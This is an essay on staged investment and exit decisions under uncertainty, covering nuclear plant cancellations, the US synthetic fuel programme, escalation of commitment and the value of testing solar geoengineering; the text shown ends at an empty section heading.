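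The same cut-offs apply to a plant already under construction, because only the remaining cost matters. For an average plant that was 40% complete, that cost was about $861 per kilowatt. This is almost exactly the cut-off when input-cost uncertainty is high, so a utility should have stopped work on plants that were less than 40% complete. Pindyck concluded that the result "would seem to justify" some of the cancellations.

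### Stopping for good

That conclusion assumes, as Pindyck states in a footnote, that stopping costs nothing and construction can resume later. Neither was quite true for nuclear plants. The Energy Information Administration counts contract penalties and the cost of shutting down the site among the costs of abandoning a plant. In the first of Pindyck's examples, the project would not be worth starting if stopping cost more than 0.8.

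The right to resume matters even more for the half-built plants. In the model, a utility stops building because regulations may settle down and costs may fall, and then resumes once they do. A utility that cancels for good gives up that possibility and gets nothing for its half-built plant. At a remaining cost of $861 per kilowatt, finishing an average plant would have been worth about $770 per kilowatt by the formula that treats cost as certain. So the model supports suspending such plants but not scrapping them. The Energy Information Administration likewise concluded that many of the cancelled plants could have brought net benefits if utilities had finished them, mainly by replacing power from oil and gas.

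On the other hand, the model assumes that cost estimates are correct on average, and estimates that had risen by 11% a year probably weren't. The Office of Technology Assessment's average for plants under construction in 1983 was $1,880 in 1982 dollars, already well above Pindyck's $1,435 in 1985 dollars, and some plants cost much more than the average.

The Zimmer plant in Ohio was 97% complete, and its owners had spent $1.7 billion on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission halted construction in November 1982, partly because it could not be sure that the builders had followed their permit. *Zimmer conversion is one of a kind*, an article in the trade magazine *Electrical World*, reports that meeting the Commission's standards would have taken another $1.8 billion. That is about $2,250 per kilowatt for an 800-megawatt plant, more than Pindyck's value for a finished one. In January 1984 the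 owners decided to convert the plant to coal for $1.7 billion, which would give them 1,300 megawatts. How complete a plant is can therefore be a very poor guide to the remaining cost.

Pindyck's firm also bears all of its own losses, but the utilities did not. Regulators most often let a utility recover the cost of a cancelled plant from its customers over ten years. The Energy Information Administration estimated that investors in that case bore about a quarter to a third of the loss, and customers and taxpayers bore the rest. It pointed out that the tax relief for cancelled plants gave utilities an extra incentive to cancel at a late stage. Passing on losses also gives utilities less reason to be careful about starting a plant.

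### Georgia and South Carolina

Two recent projects used the same new reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000, and ended differently. Work began on two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia in 2009. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024), they were originally expected to cost $14 billion and both be running by 2017. They began commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, and the agency put their cost at more than $30 billion. Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate* gives a final cost of $36.8 billion, which works out to about $16,500 per kilowatt, compared with $6,300 in the original estimate.

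The other pair was at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 with both projects over budget. The owners in Georgia took over construction. The owners in South Carolina abandoned their reactors that July after spending about $9 billion. One of the two reactors was about 48% complete, according to S&P Global (2025).

The South Carolina project may resume. Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility that now holds the site, maintained the equipment for eight years. In December 2025 it announced terms under which Brookfield Asset Management, the majority owner of Westinghouse, would pay it $2.7 billion in cash if Brookfield decides to finish the reactors. Santee Cooper would also receive a share of the completed plant, with a target of 25%. Santee Cooper says Brookfield aims to decide in the first quarter of 2028.

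The Summer reactors could still be built after work stopped, but the new developers must apply for licences again. The American Nuclear Society's *Santee Cooper opts to reboot Summer reactor project* notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended the original licences in 2019 at the owners' request. If the developers go ahead, construction will have stopped for more than ten years. Customers are still paying for the first attempt.

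Meanwhile, South Carolina has been able to learn from Georgia's experience, and other companies could do the same by waiting. S&P Global (2024) quotes Tim Echols, one of Georgia's utility regulators: "We paid the learning curve for all of America." Pindyck's model counts only the information that a firm can use itself, so it leaves out this benefit to others. A company that also ignores the benefit will be slower to build the first plant than would be best for the country, and each company has a reason to let another go first. Echols said he would vote for another reactor only if the federal government covered cost overruns.

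It is less clear how much of the learning other companies can use. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, among the plants of the early 1980s, the expected cost fell by 8 to 10% for each site the same utility had built on before. This suggests much of the learning stayed within the company. Brookfield can draw on Westinghouse's experience, but it will have to build in South Carolina to learn how much that experience reduces the cost there.

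## Synthetic fuel from coal and funding in stages

In 1980 the United States was deciding whether to subsidise an industry that would make liquid fuel from coal. Oil prices had jumped twice since 1973, and the country had plenty of coal. South Africa was already making such fuel, but nobody knew what it would cost to make on a large scale in America. Published estimates ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel, when oil cost about $30. Much of this uncertainty was what Pindyck later called technical uncertainty, which only building plants could resolve.

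The debate was largely about a "crash program". *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980), an article on the law Congress passed that year, cites a congressional report on the pros and cons of such a program. Critics doubted that the fuel would be profitable. Economists who compared costs in the Cato Institute's *Synthetic Fuels* expected conventional fuels to stay cheaper for at least several years.

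Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, argued that the government could pay for one step at a time and use the results to decide about the next. It did not have to choose between a huge industry by 1990 and nothing at all, so a crash programme was the wrong thing to debate. For now, it only had to decide whether the fuel looked promising enough to investigate further.

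They also needed a reason for the government to pay, and found most of the usual ones unconvincing. The exception was that the first company to build bears the risk, while others learn from the result without bearing that risk. Georgia's reactors later illustrated this problem.

### A project in two stages

Weitzman and colleagues explained their reasoning with a simple example. A project has two stages, which cost $K_1$ and $K_2$, and it pays off only if the sponsor completes both. The expected payoff is $R$. News from the first stage raises or lowers this expectation by $\sigma_1$, with equal odds, and the second stage raises or lowers it by a smaller amount, $\sigma_2$. A sponsor who has to commit to both stages at once should reject the project if $R$ is less than $K_1 + K_2$.

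If she can stop after the first stage, she will pay for the second only after good news. The project is then worth

$$-K_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R + \sigma_1 - K_2)$$

This is positive when

$$\sigma_1 > K_1 + (K_1 + K_2 - R)$$

The term in brackets is the amount by which the whole project fails the ordinary test. So the first stage is worth funding if its news could change the expected payoff by more than its cost plus this shortfall. The second stage's news, $\sigma_2$, doesn't matter because it arrives after the sponsor's last decision.

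Suppose the first stage of a project costs 2, the second costs 10, and the expected payoff is 10. A sponsor who had to complete both stages would lose 2 on average. Now suppose she can stop after the first stage, which is equally likely to raise the expected payoff to 18 or lower it to 2. She would continue only if it rose to 18, gaining 8 after paying for the second stage. The project is therefore worth −2 + ½ × 8 = 2, so she should start. She would break even if the first stage could raise or lower the expected payoff by only 4.

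Half the time, she will stop after the first stage and lose the 2 she spent on it. As in Pindyck's two-phase example, the project is worth starting only because she can stop, so Weitzman and colleagues warn against calling this money wasted.

### The general stopping rule

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out the rule for a project with many small stages and a chance to stop after each one. At any point, let *C* be the expected cost of finishing the project and *μ* its expected payoff. The payoff is uncertain, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of *σ*, and finishing the project would remove this uncertainty. Roberts and Weitzman assume that *σ* shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so that when half the cost remains, half of the standard deviation does too. The sponsor should continue if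 and only if

$$C \le E[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,], \qquad Y \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

To find the right-hand side, draw a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*, keep only the part above *μ*, and take its average. This equals

$$\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(\mu/\sigma)}{1 - \Phi(\mu/\sigma)}$$

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve and *Φ* is the area to the left of a point under it. As the uncertainty disappears, a positive expected payoff has only to cover the remaining cost, which is the ordinary test. Greater uncertainty makes the right-hand side larger, so the sponsor can accept a worse expected payoff. Once *σ* is more than about 1.25 times *C*, it can be worth continuing even if the expected payoff is negative before counting the cost of development. The sponsor would never actually accept a negative payoff, because she would stop first.

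Weitzman and colleagues admit that no simple story explains the exact formula. Roberts and Weitzman's example of a seismic test for oil makes the intuition behind it easier to see. An oil company may expect to lose money by drilling in a certain place, but the test is cheap and could change that expectation.

The assumption about how quickly uncertainty shrinks is mainly a convenience. Roberts and Weitzman defend it partly by noting how little is known about the way research reduces uncertainty. As in Pindyck's model, the case for starting is stronger if the early stages reveal more than their share of the information.

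### What the rule implied for synthetic fuel

Weitzman and colleagues considered an industry that would produce a million barrels a day and start in ten years, with an interest rate of 5% above inflation. They estimated that $10 billion of subsidies would pay for three to five full-sized plants, each using a different process. Building and running them would remove $10 a barrel of uncertainty about the industry's eventual cost, measured as a standard deviation. On these figures, the government should continue as long as the expected cost was no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil.

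This is a very permissive rule. For each dollar per barrel that the fuel cost more than oil, the country would lose about $3.9 billion in present value over the life of the industry. With a gap of $11, it would expect to lose about $43 billion if it had to build the industry, plus the $10 billion in subsidies. Committing irrevocably would make sense only if the fuel was expected to be about $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil.

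Engineers' figures implied a cost of $34 a barrel. Weitzman and colleagues thought these were best-case projections and added $10 for overruns, which brought the expected cost to $44. That was $14 above the price of oil and $3 too high to justify starting.

But the gap that mattered was the one in 1990, when the industry would begin. For that gap to fall to $11, real oil prices would have to rise by 1.5% a year if only the cost of coal, about $12 of the $44, rose with them, or by 3.2% a year if half of the total cost did. Weitzman and colleagues found such increases plausible and concluded that the government should start.

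They also gave a reason for doubt. For more than 25 years, experts had estimated that synthetic fuel would cost a little more than oil, and when oil prices jumped, so did the estimates. If this pattern continued, the gap might never close. Their figure for the uncertainty was rough, since it came largely from conversations with energy specialists. Of the nine combinations of subsidy and uncertainty they tried, only five gave a cut-off of $11 or more.

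Even on their own assumptions, the fuel would probably never be worth producing. If the government completed the whole programme, the fuel had about a 14% chance of turning out cheaper than oil with a gap of $11, and about an 8% chance with a gap of $14. The argument for starting depended on a small chance of a large gain and on the government's willingness to stop otherwise.

The rule also becomes stricter as the government spends money, because there is less left to learn. Once it has spent half of the $10 billion, the largest acceptable gap would be $5.50. If the gap was still $11 by then, the government should already have stopped, even if nothing had gone wrong. Weitzman and colleagues said that it should drop the programme if expectations stayed the same for some time.

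The $11 cut-off assumes that the government can stop at any moment. Weitzman and colleagues also calculated cut-offs for a programme with only one stopping point, after it had spent all the subsidies but before it built the industry. Each was less than half as high as the corresponding cut-off for a programme that could stop at any moment. The table shows the effect in their main case. The last row gives their figures, and the other rows follow from the same assumptions.

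| Chances to stop | Highest acceptable cost per barrel, compared with oil | Oil price growth needed if only coal costs follow oil | Growth needed if half of costs follow oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.50 below | 6.5% a year | 11.2% a year |
| One, after all the subsidies | $3.35 above | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| Two, halfway and at the end | $5.40 above | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| At any time | $11.00 above | 1.5% | 3.2% |

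They suspected that three or four stopping points would be nearly as good as an unlimited number. This seems optimistic, since two stopping points produce only about half of the full cut-off. A government that expected to review the programme only once or twice would have needed much faster growth in oil prices to justify starting it.

The model also treats the future price of oil as known and leaves out the question of when to begin. But the price was very uncertain, and the government could learn about it without building anything. As in Pindyck's analysis of nuclear plants, this kind of uncertainty is a reason to wait, and it might have outweighed the reason to start.

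### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

Congress chose a crash programme in the Energy Security Act of 1980, which created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation and set production targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The first target alone required building about ten large plants with untested technology within seven years. Each would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion and consume about 7 million tons of coal a year. Congress allotted the programme $88 billion, of which slightly less than $20 billion was available immediately. Hans Landsberg of Resources for the Future recounts this history in *The Death of Synfuels* (1986).

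Oil prices began to weaken in mid-1982, and companies pulled out of their projects. In 1984 Congress dropped the production target and reduced the corporation's spending authority by nearly half. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a bill that closed the corporation the following April. It had spent about $960 million, roughly 5% of its initial funding.

Stopping was consistent with the analysis by Weitzman and colleagues, who had advised against funding the programme if people did not expect real oil prices to rise. But the country had learned little about the cost of making liquid fuel from coal, which was the question they had studied. By early 1986 nobody had built any of the large plants. Only one of the last seven projects in negotiation with the corporation involved coal liquefaction, according to Resources' *Synfuels*.

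The largest experiment was the Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. Five energy companies built it for about $2 billion, including $1.54 billion in loans that the Department of Energy guaranteed. They defaulted on the loans in August 1985. *Synthetic Fuels* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, puts the guarantee's total cost to the department at $1.64 billion.

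The department took over the plant and ran it for more than three years. The plant worked well and usually produced slightly more gas than its design capacity, although its sulphur emissions were too high. Revenues exceeded running costs by about $110 million, so the department had a financial reason to keep it open once the construction costs were sunk. However, about 90% of the revenues came from gas that pipeline companies had to buy at above-market prices under 25-year contracts, so the surplus did not show that the technology could compete.

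The department sold the plant in 1988. It received $85 million at closing and a share of future revenues, but left $120 million of the project's cash to support the plant under its new owner. The department valued the offer at about $600 million, but GAO thought about $203 million was more accurate.

The type of subsidy affected how much the government could lose. At Great Plains, the government had guaranteed a loan and had to pay when the owners walked away. For other projects, it promised a minimum price for whatever the plant produced. Landsberg notes that such guarantees cost the government nothing until a plant produces fuel. A shale oil plant in Colorado had a $400 million price guarantee, but technical problems kept it from performing. The company therefore bore the risk that the plant would not work.

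Landsberg thought that the programme should have aimed from the start to gather information, and that production targets had distorted it. He also feared that abolishing the corporation would be unwise, because coal might become competitive when oil prices rose again. In his view, Congress had made an all-or-nothing decision in 1980 and was tempted to make the opposite one in 1985.

### Why sponsors keep going

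The synthetic fuel programme stopped after spending a small part of its budget. Many projects continue long after their prospects have become poor, which defeats the purpose of funding them in stages.

Part of the reason is psychological. The sunk-cost fallacy is one cause of what psychologists call escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more and more into a failing course of action. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company developing a plane that radar could not detect. The company had spent 90% of its $10 million research budget when a competitor began selling a better plane. Of 48 people, 41 chose to spend the last $1 million on finishing the project. When a different group was told about the same competitor but the company had not started the project, only 10 of 60 people wanted to spend $1 million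 on it.

Barry Staw had found in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) that personal responsibility makes the problem worse. In his experiment with 240 business students, some chose which of a company's two divisions should receive $10 million for research and then learned how it had performed. Others learned that a previous manager had made this choice. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the divisions. After poor results, students gave an average of $13.1 million to the division they had chosen, but $9.4 million to one that someone else had chosen. After good results, the averages were much closer, at $9.2 million and $8.4 million.

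These were imaginary decisions with no real money at stake, so we can learn little from the exact figures about how a government or company would behave. But Staw's result suggests that the person who started a project is a poor choice to decide whether it should continue.

Political incentives can have the same effect even if nobody makes a psychological mistake. Cohen and Noll (1983) argue in *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology* that once a government has begun a project, politicians have reasons to rush the research and move on to a large demonstration. They also have reasons to continue after they know the costs exceed the expected benefits, and to redefine the project's goals so that commercial success matters less. Cohen and Noll found this pattern in the space shuttle and the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee.

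The breeder reactor was supposed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Cohen describes its history in an interview with Anne Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. The programme began in the 1960s, when people expected rapid growth in electricity use, a shortage of uranium and a boom in ordinary reactors. By 1975 it was clear that all three expectations were wrong, but the government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years. As its estimated cost grew, the government cut research that might have improved later breeder reactors. Subcontractors across the country benefited from the spending, which gave many members of Congress a reason to support it.

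Cohen and Noll later examined six federal technology programmes. Cohen told Michaud that only the communications satellite had proved worthwhile in cost-benefit terms, though she regarded the solar cell programme as a technological success. She called the other four failures because the government did not change them when the evidence became unfavourable, not because they had lost money. She also observed that scientists have a reason to propose large projects, because small ones are easy to cancel.

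Political support can also disappear too quickly. Cohen said that when the price of oil fell, politicians lost interest in alternative energy and funding "dropped like a rock". She and Noll did not regret the end of the synthetic fuel programme. Regulation's *New Technology Policy* says the government wasted $3 billion on it and quotes their judgement that it had "a quality of madness". But a government that stops because the public has lost interest is not acting on what it learned from the project, and it could just as easily cancel a good one.

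### Making the exit credible

In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal argue more generally that the value of an option depends on the holder's willingness to abandon it. Abandoning a financial option is straightforward because it has an expiry date and a visible market price. But the people running a research project can change its design or look for a different use for it, so they can nearly always argue that it will succeed with a little more work. Adner and Levinthal conclude that managers should not treat a project as an option if nobody can say what would count as failure.

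The two-stage example shows how much this matters. The project was worth 2 if the sponsor always stopped after bad news. Continuing after bad news would lose her another 8. If there is a probability *q* that she will continue anyway, the project is worth

$$-2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8q = 2 - 4q$$

If she is more likely than not to continue after bad news, she should not start. If she is certain to continue (*q* = 1), the project is worth −2, the same as if she had committed to both stages at the start. An analyst who assumes that decision-makers always stop after bad news will therefore recommend too many projects.

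The usual reply is that sponsors should decide in advance what result would make them stop. Some experimental evidence supports this. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways of reducing escalation and found that it helped to have people set minimum targets before they saw the results, and to judge them by how they made the decision instead of by how it turned out. The falling cut-off for synthetic fuel could have served as such a target. The government could have announced in 1980 that it would stop if the expected gap was still above $5.50 after it had spent $5 billion. Someone other than the programme's managers would have had to estimate the gap, since the managers could have kept the programme going with an optimistic forecast.

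Adner and Levinthal anticipated this reply and pointed out a drawback. Research often produces something useful that nobody was looking for, and a sponsor who strictly applies a fixed rule may discard it. If the sponsor can change the goals, she can keep such discoveries, but she can also keep a failing project alive.

A rule can also be too strict about disappointing results. Webster, Fisher-Vanden and colleagues (2015), in *Should We Give Up After Solyndra*, studied how to divide research money between two clean energy technologies when one is cheaper now but the other might improve much more. Solyndra was a solar panel manufacturer that received $539 million in federally guaranteed loans and went bankrupt in 2011. Solar power was then still much more expensive than wind, and some people argued that the government should stop supporting solar.

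In their model, the more expensive technology is worth funding, and the best amount of funding increases if the possible gains are skewed, with a small chance of a breakthrough and a large chance of little progress. Most early results will then be disappointing even if the research is worth continuing, so Webster and colleagues conclude that poor early results do not necessarily justify stopping. A sponsor should still consider them. A good exit rule depends on how much a result changes the chance of a breakthrough, and she has to estimate this before the research begins, when she has less reason to defend the research.

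The rule also needs someone with the power to enforce it. Cohen suggested separating the science budget from the technology development budget, so that an expensive demonstration could not take money from basic research. Price guarantees limit the government's losses without requiring anyone to admit failure, because a company that cannot produce the fuel is not paid. AI companies that review projects in stages face the same question of who can stop a project when its managers want to continue.

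## Solar geoengineering and the value of a test

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. It is much harder to divide into stages than synthetic fuel, because a small trial would reveal almost nothing about its effects on the climate. A government could test synthetic fuel one plant at a time, since a single plant shows a good deal about what a whole industry would cost.

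### The proposal

In the most studied version of solar geoengineering, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, where it would form a haze of tiny reflective particles. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) puts the share of sunlight to be reflected at around 0.5 to 1%. This would offset some of the effects of greenhouse gases, but only as long as someone kept replacing the particles.

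Large volcanic eruptions do the same thing. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C in 1992 and warmed again as the particles fell out. The method would therefore almost certainly lower the average temperature.

The side effects are much less certain. After Pinatubo, the Asian summer monsoon brought far less rain and the ozone layer thinned. Reflecting sunlight also doesn't cancel greenhouse warming evenly, so some regions could end up with a worse climate even if the global average improved. Weaker summer rains in Africa and Asia could affect the food and water supplies of more than 2 billion people, so a decision-maker would most want to know how regional rainfall would change.

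### The case that only full-scale use is a test

In 2010 Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and three co-authors argued that nobody could test the method without using it at full scale, partly because of how the particles grow. An aircraft can release some sulphur into clean air and measure what forms in the first few hours. But a lasting programme would keep adding sulphur to an existing haze, which would make the old particles grow. Larger particles cool the Earth less effectively, so the programme would need more sulphur. Nobody can observe this growth without first creating the haze.

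The other part was about the weather, which varies so much from year to year that it hides small effects. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 each released at most a tenth as much sulphur dioxide as Pinatubo, and scientists could not distinguish any effect on the climate from ordinary variation. Robock and his co-authors concluded that a measurable test would have to be large and last about a decade, which would amount to carrying out the proposal. Limiting the test to the Arctic would not contain its effects, because in simulations the cooling spread south to 30°N and weakened the monsoons.

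### Signal, noise and the length of a trial

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that a weaker trial could measure some of the climate's responses if it ran for long enough. They dimmed the sun on a regular cycle in a UK Met Office climate model. A pattern that repeats every few years is easier to find in the data than a small, steady cooling, which is hard to tell apart from other slow changes.

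The strength of a trial, *u*, is the reduction in the energy the planet absorbs, in watts per square metre. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts. Let *s* be the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the response to one watt with the natural variation in a year. Random variation averages out in proportion to the square root of the number of years, *N*, so the error in the measured response, as a fraction of the response itself, is

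$$\sigma = \frac{1}{s\,u\sqrt{N}} \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N = \frac{1}{(s\,u\,\sigma)^2}$$

Because *u* is squared, a trial of half the strength takes four times as long to reach the same accuracy. Halving the error also takes four times as long. The table applies the formula to the signal-to-noise ratios that MacMynowski and colleagues found in their model.

| Response to measure | *s* | Years at 1 watt, 50% error | Years at 1 watt, 25% error | Years at half a watt, 25% error |
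|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 23 | 93 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 | 147 |
| Temperature over India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 | 588 |
| Rainfall over India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 | 878 |

The formula gives 23 years for temperature and 55 for rainfall, in agreement with the published results. MacMynowski and colleagues say a one-watt trial would need about 20 years to measure the global temperature response to within 25%, and about 50 years to measure the response of Indian rainfall to within 50%.

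They also say that a trial could provide a meaningful test within a decade, but that test is less demanding. A ten-year trial at 0.4 watts would show, with 90% confidence, that the temperature response to a forcing as large as that from doubling carbon dioxide was no more than 1.5°C above the measured value. By the formula, the error after such a trial would still be about 95% of the response. The trial could rule out an extremely strong response, which is useful because such a response would bring the worst climate risks, but it would reveal little else.

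The reply succeeds for global temperature but mostly fails for the monsoon. One watt is more than a quarter of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, so 55 years at that strength would not be a small trial. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that it could accurately be called "sub-scale deployment". Even at the full 3.7 watts, measuring the response of Indian rainfall to within 25% would take about 16 years.

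Changes are even harder to detect in smaller areas. At one watt, detecting a change in local temperature would take more than 50 years across most of the planet, and longer for rainfall. This is partly reassuring, because a change that takes so long to detect is small compared with normal variations in weather. But it also means that if a drought occurred during the trial, nobody could say with any confidence whether the trial had caused it.

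The simulations dimmed the sun directly, so they do not address Robock's point about particle growth. They also depend on switching the cooling on and off, and the results could be harder to interpret if the aim were simply to keep temperatures down. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues, in *Solar Geoengineering, Learning, and Experimentation*, found that using solar geoengineering would slow learning under current conditions because it would bring the change in temperature closer to zero, where it is harder to distinguish from the weather. Some use is still worthwhile in their model because of the cooling, despite the loss of information.

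### What eruptions and small experiments can show

Volcanic eruptions cool the planet on a scale that nobody could responsibly attempt as an experiment, and we can put more trust in a climate model that reproduces their effects. But they are a poor guide to how a lasting programme would affect rainfall. Land cools faster than the sea, and the monsoon depends on the difference in temperature between them, so a brief cooling disturbs the rains more than a lasting one. In simulations by MacMynowski and colleagues, the change in Indian rainfall for each degree of global cooling was up to seven times as large on a two-year cycle as over the long run. The weak monsoon of 1992 therefore probably exaggerates what a steady programme would do, and a trial that switched on and off every year or two would exaggerate it in the same way.

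Small outdoor experiments can help reduce uncertainty about how the particles form and grow. In September 2026 Reflective, an organisation working on the subject, published a plan for deciding whether anyone could ever use the method responsibly. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, explains that current models disagree by a factor of about two on how much cooling a tonne of sulphur would produce, and that about 40% of this disagreement comes from how the particles form and grow. The first outdoor experiments would release roughly 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total, about one two-millionth of what Pinatubo released, and measure the particles directly.

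Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* gives these estimates for each phase:

| Phase | Time | Cost | Reduction in uncertainty about cooling per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, laboratory work and existing data | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | – |
| Small outdoor experiments on particles | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | about 25% |
| Larger, sustained release to see how particles spread | 4–11 years | $270 million–1.14 billion | about 66% in total |
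| Monitored cooling | ongoing | not yet estimated | – |

Some of the work can overlap, so Gruener estimates that it would take at least ten years and $370 million to reach a well-informed decision about whether to begin cooling. After each outdoor phase, independent reviewers would check the evidence against criteria set in advance, and the programme would stop or repeat the work if the results fell short. This is close to the exit rule that escalation researchers recommend. However, the reductions in uncertainty are Reflective's own forecasts, and nobody has run the experiments yet.

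The plan would answer much of Robock's objection about particles, but it would do much less to resolve uncertainty about regional rainfall. Better knowledge of the haze would improve the models' predictions, but researchers could compare those predictions with actual rainfall only in the last phase, once the cooling had begun.

### Why a long test is a commitment

If a programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had offset would return quickly, because the particles last for a year or two while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Robock and colleagues noted that in every simulation up to then, temperatures rose much faster after a sudden stop than if the method had never been used.

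Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.2°C a decade, and a programme cancels this for 50 years. By the end, it is offsetting 1°C of warming. If half of that returned within five years of a sudden stop, the planet would warm at 1°C a decade, five times the original rate, and farmers and ecosystems would have far less time to adapt.

The danger of stopping depends on how much warming the programme is hiding. In the model used by MacMynowski and colleagues, doubling carbon dioxide gradually over 70 years warms the planet by 2.2°C. At that ratio, a steady trial at 0.4 watts per square metre would hide about 0.2°C, one at 1 watt about 0.6°C, and a full programme 2.2°C. A weak trial is therefore fairly safe to stop, but it has to run for much longer to produce an answer. Switching the cooling on and off would prevent a large amount of hidden warming from building up, but it would cause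 bigger swings in rainfall.

In Pindyck's nuclear example and the synthetic fuel programme, the right to stop made a doubtful project worth starting. That right is worth less for solar geoengineering because stopping itself does damage, which grows with the size of the programme. Robock and his co-authors warned that the operators would have to reduce the haze slowly even if the trial appeared to be causing crop failures. The risk from stopping would shrink if countries cut emissions and removed carbon dioxide during the programme, because the haze would then be masking less warming.

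### What imperfect information is worth

Since no practical test would settle the matter, the relevant quantity is the expected value of imperfect information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing partly reliable evidence. For the invented technology, the 80% test was worth 26.4, compared with 48 for certainty.

Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022) estimated this value for the whole world in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*. (David Keith also co-wrote the reply to Robock.) They used a version of DICE, a standard model of the climate and the economy, in which one benevolent planner chooses how much to cut emissions, remove carbon dioxide and reflect sunlight. The planner is unsure how well reflecting sunlight offsets the harm from greenhouse gases across different regions. It can remove between 45% and 99% of global climate damage, depending on which of five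 possibilities is true. They then compared total consumption up to 2200, discounted at 3% a year, with and without better information.

Perfect information in 2020 would have been worth about $9.3 trillion. Reducing the uncertainty by a third in 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, mostly because the planner could prevent more climate damage rather than spend less on cutting emissions. Harding and colleagues put the cost of a large research programme at around $2 billion. They say their estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or more, which would still leave the benefit at hundreds of times the cost.

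The value of perfect information falls by only about $0.4 trillion for each decade of delay, to about $5 trillion if it arrives in 2120. Harding and colleagues stress the gains from learning early, but the same figures suggest that a careful programme with pauses between its stages would keep most of the value.

They also calculated the cost of misjudging how well the method works. If the planner believes it works perfectly when it works poorly, and never finds out, the loss is about $115 trillion. The opposite mistake costs about $95 trillion. In another calculation, the planner learns the truth in 2050. Extreme overconfidence until then costs $1.9 trillion, while a worldwide ban on using the method until then costs about $10 trillion.

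The last comparison is less informative than it looks, because a ban is bound to look expensive in this model. Even in the worst of the five cases, the method removes nearly half of the damage, and the planner still uses a good deal of it whatever she learns. The model also fixes the direct harms, such as ozone loss, at 0.1% of world output per watt, and it assumes a single planner in charge until 2200, who has no reason to stop suddenly.

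The $4.5 trillion is also not the value of any particular experiment. In the model, the information arrives in a given year without anyone running a test. The model's uncertainty is about how evenly the method works across regions, whereas Reflective's experiments would mostly reduce uncertainty about how much cooling each tonne of sulphur produces. The 25% reduction that Reflective expects from its small experiments is therefore not comparable to the one-third reduction that Harding and colleagues valued.

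### Does research create momentum towards use?

Many critics oppose even harmless experiments. Some fear that research will create a group of scientists, companies and officials who have an interest in using the method and will push for it whatever the results. Others fear moral hazard, meaning that people will do less to cut emissions if they think there is another way to cool the planet.

This disagreement depends on how likely research is to lock in a mistake. By Harding and colleagues' figures, research is worth $4.5 trillion, and making the planner wildly overconfident until 2050 costs only $1.9 trillion, so research would be a good idea even if it had that effect. But the planner corrects her mistake as soon as she learns the truth, and critics fear that real institutions would not. If research raised the chance of the permanent $115 trillion mistake by more than about four percentage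 points, it would do more harm than good, unless it also made the opposite mistake less likely. This is a rough calculation from an extreme case, but it shows that even a small chance of lock-in matters.

The history of outdoor experiments gives little support to the idea that research inevitably leads to use. Between 1993 and 2009, scientists added iron to the ocean in about a dozen experiments to make plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. No country went on to do this on a large scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* uses this history to argue that experiments need not lead to deployment.

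Stratospheric experiments have had trouble starting. Harvard scientists, including Keith, planned to release up to about two kilograms of material from a balloon and study how it behaved. In 2021 they called off a preparatory flight in Sweden that would have released nothing, after objections from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

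Two studies also provide evidence against moral hazard among the public. *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022) reports an experiment with about 340,000 people on Facebook, in which mentioning solar geoengineering or carbon removal made little or no difference to their support for a large American environmental group. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no drop in average support for cutting emissions.

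But the critics are worried about politicians and companies at least as much as about the public. In July 2026 a former adviser to President Trump said that research on the method might also provide a temporary lifeline for fossil fuels (Hiar, 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*). Critics had expected someone to make this argument, though one remark doesn't prove that research will delay emission cuts. The breeder reactor shows that a programme can survive for years after the reasons for it have gone, once enough people are earning money from it. The iron experiments and the Harvard balloon never had that kind of support, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to a programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

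### Companies and governments in 2026

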